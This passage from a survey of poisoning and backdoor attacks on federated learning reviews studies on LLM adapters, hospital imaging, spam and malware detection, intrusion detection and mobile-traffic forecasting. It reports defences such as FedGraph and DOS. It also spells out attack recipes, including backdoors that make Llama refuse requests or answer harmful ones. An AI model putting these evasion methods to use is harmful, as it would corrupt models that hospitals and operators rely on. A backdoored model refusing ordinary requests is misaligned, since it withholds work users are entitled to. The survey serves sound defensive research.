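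Krum and FreqFed, which analyses the frequency patterns in updates, kept the attack's success rate near zero when fewer than half the clients were affected but failed when more than half were. A conventional attacker would struggle to reach that many clients, whereas a popular public dataset could put the same poisoned examples on most of them at once.

### Defences for adapters

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that clients with the same backdoor send unusually similar updates. The server computes the cosine similarity between every two updates and links clients whose similarity exceeds 0.8, where 1 means the updates point in the same direction. It then measures how many links each client has, how often the client lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest. The server clusters clients by these measures and keeps only the majority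 group.

The experiments used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. In one task, a trigger made the model respond negatively. With plain averaging, five kinds of backdoor succeeded between 44% and 92% of the time on Llama, and the model almost never gave the attacker's response without the trigger. With the defenses FLAME and FreqFed, the backdoors still succeeded 49% to 94% of the time. FLAME caught at most 31% of malicious updates and discarded at least 40% of honest ones, so it sometimes strengthened the attack. FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates on average, discarded 2.3% of honest ones, and reduced the success rate to zero.

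With FedGraph, some backdoors that made Llama refuse requests or answer harmful ones still succeeded 15% to 21% of the time, although according to the abstract it consistently brings success rates below 10%. Under plain averaging, the attack meant to make Llama answer harmful requests worked almost as often without the trigger as with it. The attack had apparently weakened the model's refusals in general, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

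Strong noise for differential privacy also reduced the success rate to zero, but it made the model produce nonsense. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a good language model usually scores well below 100. Even FedGraph's model scored 353, and the model trained with plain averaging scored about 256,000, so probably none of the models in this comparison was fit for use.

The table in Chen and colleagues' paper suggests that varied client data makes backdoors less effective, in line with the earlier results on images, although they write the opposite. Under plain averaging, the average success rate was 56% with the most varied data and 66% with IID data. But varied data made detection harder. FedGraph caught 85% of malicious updates in the most varied setting, and only 56% for one kind of backdoor.

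Ye and colleagues compared updates and did not find the similarity that FedGraph relies on, possibly because their clients trained on varied harmful requests from two datasets, while Chen and colleagues' malicious clients all taught the model the same response to the same trigger. A lone attacker's update would have no other malicious update to match, and a group of attackers could try to make their updates differ.

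Adapters also create a weakness that older defences did not have to address. Clients send $A$ and $B$ separately, and a server that checks each matrix on its own does not check their product $BA$, which is the actual change to the model. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that exploits this in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and honest clients send values between −1 and 1 for both, but a large value of one usually comes with a small value of the other, so the product is about 0.1. A malicious client can send 1 for both. Each number is within the normal range, but the product is about ten times the usual size.

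The attack worked on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2 models without any training data or cooperation between malicious clients, and standard anomaly detectors did not flag it. A server could fix this weakness by multiplying the matrices before checking them, but it would then have to handle much larger updates and would see each client's full contribution.

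## Hospitals, network security and traffic forecasting

A malicious hospital in a group of ten has about a tenth of the influence over every parameter in every round, but contracts between the members make it hard for an attacker to get in. Systems that detect spam or forecast mobile traffic have more clients, but their data gives an attacker other ways to poison the model.

### One hospital in ten

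*Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging* (Alkhunaizi, Kamzolov et al., 2022) divided 191,456 chest X-rays equally among ten clients and trained a model to recognise 13 conditions. It measured the model's performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray showing a condition than to a random one without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the AUC averaged over all conditions and rounds.

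| Rule | No attack | One client flips labels | Two flip labels, two send noise | Four send noise and scaled-up models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Krum | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| DOS | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

DOS (distance-based outlier suppression) is the paper's own rule. The server measures how far each client's model is from the others, converts the distances into an outlier score $r_i$, and gives each client a weight proportional to $e^{-r_i}$. If nine honest hospitals score 1 and a malicious one scores 4, the malicious hospital gets about 0.55% of the total weight, compared with 10% under equal weighting. In a second test, on photos of skin lesions that differed between clients, DOS kept the AUC at about 0.70 until half the clients were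 malicious, but the AUC fell to 0.55 when 60% were.

One hospital flipping labels hardly affected the chest X-ray model, even under plain averaging. *Histopathological Image Classification and Vulnerability Analysis using Federated Learning* (2023) reports more harm from the same share of clients. Accuracy on a skin cancer dataset fell noticeably as one of ten clients flipped more of its labels.

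DOS also depends on malicious models being unusual. *DISBELIEVE* (Joshi, Upadhya and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that avoids this. The malicious hospitals first train honestly and share their models and data with one another. The attacker averages their models, then trains the average to make as many mistakes as possible. Training stops when the model is as far from the original average as the two most different of the averaged models were from each other. All the malicious hospitals then send the resulting model.

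As with min-max, the attacker can move further when the clients differ more, for example because hospitals use different scanners or treat different patients. When clients send gradients, a variant uses the smallest distance between two malicious clients' gradients instead, because a gradient that points the wrong way already stands out.

Joshi and colleagues tested the attack on chest X-rays, skin lesions and microscope images of breast tissue, against the defenses DOS, Krum and the trimmed mean. It lowered the model's performance by up to 28%, but three or four of the ten clients were malicious. An attacker might corrupt one hospital in a group of ten, but corrupting four would be far harder. The attack needs at least two malicious clients because it measures a distance between them.

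### Diagnoses that only a few hospitals see

A small fall in the average can hide a large fall for one disease. Suppose the flipped labels in the chest X-ray test harmed only one of the 13 conditions. A drop of 0.01 in the average would mean a drop of 0.13 for that condition, such as from 0.70 to 0.57, which is close to guessing. Alkhunaizi and colleagues note that label flipping harms the targeted class but give no figure for the harm.

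The clearest measurement for a single class comes from *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances*, which describes a model that sorts power supply faults by type. Without a defence, a targeted attack reduced the model's accuracy on one type to nearly 0%. A median-based defence raised it to about 93% when 10% to 40% of clients were malicious.

Poisoning may be easier for rare diseases because a few hospitals can hold most of the examples. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested label flipping on non-medical images and found that success depended on how much of the targeted class the attacker relabelled, rather than on the share of clients that were malicious. A single malicious client among ten held only 31 training images of circles, the targeted class, and flipping their labels had no effect. Three malicious clients held 64% of the circles, and relabelling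 these made the attack succeed 12.6% of the time after 50 rounds.

In a hypothetical example, ten hospitals with 1,000 scans each train a model together. Only 50 of the 10,000 scans show a certain rare tumour, and 40 of those are at one of the hospitals, a specialist centre. The centre makes up 10% of the clients but holds 80% of the tumour scans. If it labels them all as benign, the model learns about this tumour from mostly false labels. Even if the model then misses every case, its overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point. A hospital with only one such scan could have almost no effect on the model by relabelling it.

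Even if the specialist centre is honest, a rule such as DOS might give it little weight, as other robust rules have done with honest clients that had rare digits or unusual photos of planes. The model would then lose its best source of examples.

*Towards Robust Federated Learning* varied how much clients' data differed in experiments on medical images, and found that larger differences made poisoning more harmful. Poisoning did less damage with FedNova, which corrects for clients taking different numbers of training steps, than with federated averaging. This supports the idea that differences between hospitals help an attacker, but the result concerns the model's overall accuracy, not its accuracy on rare diseases.

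### Backdoors in medical models

In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in models that use hospital records to predict whether a patient will die. They poisoned less than 5% of the data, and the backdoor worked 97% of the time on average across three types of model. They trained the models centrally, but in a federation of ten equally large hospitals, one hospital could poison 5% of all records by altering half of its own. Averaging the hospitals' updates might change how well the backdoor works.

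*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor in a federated setting with only five clients. In its threat model, the attacker controls one client, which would have a fifth of the total influence. Each client's data consisted mostly of one class. The clients trained a classifier on top of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and left CLIP's image encoder unchanged.

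The table compares federated averaging with FedProx, which penalises a client's model during local training for moving far from the global model.

| Method | Images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after attack | Backdoor success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federated averaging | Organs in CT scans | 90.1% | 33.2% | 70.8% |
| Federated averaging | Bowel tissue | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.9% |
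| Federated averaging | Kidney cells | 59.0% | 32.1% | 100% |
| FedProx | Organs in CT scans | 76.1% | 61.3% | 50.2% |
| FedProx | Bowel tissue | 75.5% | 76.0% | 50.7% |
| FedProx | Kidney cells | 46.0% | 45.0% | 99.8% |

Under federated averaging, the attack ruined the model's overall accuracy instead of hiding a backdoor in it. The kidney-cell model had an accuracy of 32.07% and an attack success rate of 100%, exactly the same as under a second training method, so it may have given every image the attacker's label.

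The results with FedProx were more dangerous because a routine test would not have revealed the attack. The bowel-tissue and kidney-cell models kept their accuracy on clean data, yet the trigger worked half the time in one and almost always in the other. FedProx's penalty, which keeps clients close to the global model, limits the damage but may also help a backdoor go unnoticed.

Other attacks are designed to keep accuracy high. Sudheer TM and colleagues attacked a vision transformer, a type of image model that divides each picture into small patches, by spreading a trigger over the patches. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time against each of seven defences, including Krum, the median, FLAME and FoolsGold, and the model stayed accurate on clean images.

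*Minimal data poisoning attack in federated learning for medical image classification* describes an attack that changes less of each scan to make the poisoning harder to notice. It chooses where to distort the scan using attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the model's answer.

### Spam and malware

A phone company may want to learn from the spam its customers receive without reading their messages. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how well federated learning does this when some clients are malicious. One model classified 52,692 text messages as spam or ordinary, and another classified 8,510 Android apps as malware or harmless. Half the messages were spam, and half the apps were malware.

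In the main experiments, the server selected 20 of 200 clients per round and took the plain average of their updates. Bi and colleagues considered it realistic for up to 5% of clients to be malicious in data poisoning and up to 1% in model poisoning. These limits are far higher than the 0.1% and 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed.

The first table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when malicious clients flipped all their labels. The last two columns are for 20 organisations that all took part in every round.

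| Malicious share | Spam, 200 devices | Malware, 200 devices | Spam, 20 organisations | Malware, 20 organisations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 9.7 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 41.8 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 98.6 | 8.0 | 50.2 | 3.6 |

When 5% of clients were malicious, a realistic share, the loss of accuracy was negligible. At 40%, the spam filter's accuracy fell by 98.6 percentage points, to zero. This result is suspicious because a coin toss would classify half the messages correctly, and most clients were still honest. It may reflect a failed training run.

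Bi and colleagues doubt that an attacker could flip all of a client's labels. An attacker might poison the spam filter by sending disguised spam and hoping that the phone's owner doesn't report it, but the owner would still label other messages honestly. When 40% of clients had only a quarter of their labels flipped, accuracy fell by 0.8 points for spam and 1.2 for malware.

This result makes sense if the total share of false labels matters more than the number of clients that hold them. If all clients have equally large datasets, flipping a quarter of the labels at 40% of clients makes 10% of all labels false, as does flipping every label at 10% of clients. The next table uses Bi and colleagues' figures to compare such pairs.

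| False labels overall | How they were distributed | Spam, points lost | Malware, points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | All labels on 10% of clients | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 10% | A quarter of the labels on 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 20% | All labels on 20% of clients | 9.7 | 2.0 |
| 20% | Half the labels on 40% | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 30% | All labels on 30% of clients | 41.8 | 3.3 |
| 30% | Three quarters of the labels on 40% | 45.8 | 1.5 |

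For spam, the two arrangements gave similar results at 10% and 30%. They differed more at 20%, but the loss of 9.7 points has a standard deviation of 14.5, so that difference means little. For medical images, *Towards Robust Federated Learning* found instead that the number of malicious clients mattered more than the share of data each one poisoned. The two findings are compatible if a client's influence levels off once it has poisoned much of its data.

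A low poisoning rate also limits the damage in rounds when the server happens to select many malicious clients. If 40% of clients are malicious, they make up at least half of the 20 selected in nearly a quarter of rounds. False labels can outnumber true ones in those rounds if the malicious clients flip all their labels, but if they flip only a quarter, at least three quarters of the labels are correct whichever clients the server selects.

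Robust aggregation rules helped most when the share of malicious clients was higher than Bi and colleagues consider realistic. When 30% of clients flipped all their labels, Multi-Krum reduced the spam filter's loss from 41.8 points to 2.4, and the trimmed mean reduced it to 5.1.

Model poisoning did a little more harm at small shares of malicious clients. With 1% of clients malicious, the min-max attack lowered the spam filter's accuracy by 1.5 points, while "A Little Is Enough" had no noticeable effect. The loss rose to as much as 2.9 points when clients held different proportions of spam, but was smallest when those proportions differed most. On handwritten digits, by contrast, varied data made min-max far more harmful. The malware detector lost less than 1 point in all these tests.

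### When almost everything is harmless

These results come from balanced datasets and attackers who wanted to lower overall accuracy. Real security data is rarely balanced. If one event in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. An attacker who stopped a detector from raising any alarms would therefore lower its accuracy by at most 0.1 points, less than the 0.14 points that Bi and colleagues call negligible in their balanced test.

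Bi and colleagues tested unbalanced data, but without an attacker. When every client had four harmless apps for each malicious one, the federated detector was 98.1% accurate. With the proportions reversed, its accuracy fell to 50%, compared with 78.7% for a model trained centrally on data with the same imbalance. They considered the first case more realistic for phones and concluded that imbalance would not undermine federated detection on them. However, a four-to-one ratio is still far from the proportions on real phones, and the experiment did not test whether imbalance makes poisoning more effective.

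What is normal may also differ between clients. When each of 20 organisations had messages in only one language, the spam filter caught 91.6% of spam, compared with 99.2% when each had messages in two. The clients were honest, so an operator could not conclude from such a drop that someone was attacking the model.

The attacker's goal matters too. Bi and colleagues chose untargeted attacks because they considered them harder to carry out and more damaging. But a spammer has little reason to make the filter worse for everyone. The spammer only needs to get one campaign through, and a backdoor triggered by that campaign's messages would do this without lowering accuracy on other spam.

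Intrusion detection systems, which look for attacks in network traffic, are easier for such an attacker to poison. Many detectors train without labelled attacks. They learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything unusual, so if an attack appears in the training data, they learn to treat it as normal.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm for any kind of event with a predicted frequency below 0.1%. An attacker hacks a camera in someone's home and makes it send attack traffic slowly, so that 0.5% of events on that network are part of the attack. A detector trained only on that home's traffic would learn this frequency and raise no alarm. If the global model simply averaged the frequencies across 100 equally active homes, the attacker would need such a camera in 20 of them to avoid an alarm. Data from the other homes dilute the false pattern, but they include no examples labelled as attacks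 that would contradict it.

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) demonstrated an attack of this kind in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*. The clients were home gateways, which connect household devices to the internet. An attacker could send small amounts of malicious traffic from hacked devices to plant a backdoor that made the detector treat that traffic as harmless. The attacker did not need to control any gateway, and the attack got past existing defences against poisoning.

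Poisoning also does more damage to other kinds of detector when a larger share of clients is malicious. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Learning for Robust Anomaly Detection in Distributed Security Sensing* tested label flipping and backdoors on a system that analyses signals from security sensors. The backdoor hid triggers in short stretches of the signal so that the model would classify certain attacks as normal. Under plain averaging, both types of poisoning severely damaged the model's performance, especially when 30% of clients were malicious.

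The studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bi and colleagues found little harm because honest clients had plenty of correctly labelled spam and malware, and at most 5% of clients were malicious in the cases they considered realistic. The attack on home gateways had a narrower goal and targeted a model trained only on supposedly normal traffic. In the sensor study, the share of malicious clients was at least four times that 5% limit. None of these studies changed one of these factors while keeping the others the same, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

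### Forecasting mobile traffic

A forecasting model outputs a number instead of a class, so an attacker has no class labels to swap. Mobile operators forecast how much traffic each base station will carry to prevent congestion. Zheng and Li (2022), in *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, treated base stations as the clients, since each one records its own traffic. They used data on text messages, calls and internet use from 100 locations in Milan and another 100 in Trentino, a province in northern Italy.

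Twenty of the 100 base stations were malicious, and the server selected ten per round for 100 rounds. The malicious stations did not cooperate, and each saw only its own traffic and the global models. In each round, a malicious station did the following:

1. It reversed the global model's last change by going back to the previous global model.
2. It trained that model to make larger errors on the station's own data, using a tenth of the normal learning rate.
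3. It subtracted the current global model from the result, multiplied the difference by 1,000 or more, and sent it to the server.

The stations all started by reversing the same change, so their updates pointed in similar directions although they had not communicated.

The next table shows the mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and actual traffic. The length check flags an update if its length is more than 40 times the round's median, or if it exceeds the median by more than 400 times the typical deviation from it. In the last two rows, the attackers shortened their updates to pass this check.

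| Attack and defence | Milan, texts | Milan, calls | Milan, internet | Trentino, texts | Trentino, calls | Trentino, internet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Attack, plain averaging | 1.6 billion | 2.7 billion | 35 million | 3.0 billion | 5.4 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Attack, median | 2.4 million | 3.2 million | 3.8 million | 390,000 | 87,000 | 270,000 |
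| Attack, length check | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Attack, length check and Multi-Krum | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 5.2 |

Errors this large are possible because a forecast error has no upper limit, whereas a classifier can do no worse than get every answer wrong. For text messages in Milan, the attack under plain averaging raised the average absolute error from 0.34 to 39,545. The root mean squared error was almost the same, at about 40,000. The two measures agree only if all errors are of similar size, so nearly every forecast must have been wrong by about 40,000, which an operator would notice at once.

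The median failed because the server sometimes selected, by chance, at least as many malicious stations as honest ones. With 20 malicious stations out of 100 and ten selected per round, this happens in about 2.5% of rounds, so the probability that it happens at least once in 100 rounds is about 92%. A single such round does lasting damage when an update is thousands of times too large. The trimmed mean, which dropped the two highest and two lowest values for each parameter, was even more vulnerable because the server selected three or more malicious stations in about a third of rounds.

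The length check prevents this. Its limit depends on the current round's updates. Zheng and Li argue that a fixed limit would be hard to choose because different kinds of traffic produce updates of different sizes. They had to set the multiples as high as 40 and 400 so that training without malicious clients would pass the check in every experiment. With limits this loose, attackers still more than quadrupled the error for calls in Milan when the check was the only defense.

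Adding Multi-Krum almost eliminated the remaining harm for calls and internet use in Milan. In Trentino, it made forecasts of texts and internet use worse, leaving the error for texts 90% higher than without an attack. Zheng and Li suggest that robust rules discard useful information from honest stations. Even without an attack, forecasts were much worse in Trentino than in Milan, which is consistent with Trentino's stations differing more from one another, but the experiments did not measure those differences.

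### False readings and small, steady errors

Zheng and Li also tested data poisoning, but only with centralised training. Each malicious station altered its traffic records by at most 20% of the difference between its highest and lowest readings. When 20 of the 100 stations were malicious, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.37 for internet traffic in Milan and from 0.32 to 0.58 for texts.

Traffic usually rises and falls smoothly, which helps to detect such changes. Zheng and Li added up the differences between neighbouring readings and discarded the sequences with the largest totals. For example, the differences between the readings 10, 11, 12 and 13 add up to 3. If an attacker alters the readings to 10, 13, 10 and 13, the total is 9. This check reduced the error for internet traffic from 0.37 to 0.14. A federated server never receives the readings, so it cannot run the check. The software on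 each base station could, and this might stop an attacker who can falsify readings but cannot change the software.

The check would not catch an attacker who lowers all readings by the same small proportion, because the sequence stays smooth. Small, steady errors are also hard to see in a model's overall score. Suppose a model's forecasts are typically off by 20%, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and an attacker makes all of them 5% lower. The typical error rises only to √(20² + 5²), or about 20.6%. An operator might attribute the increase to a busy week and plan 5% too little capacity for every base station.
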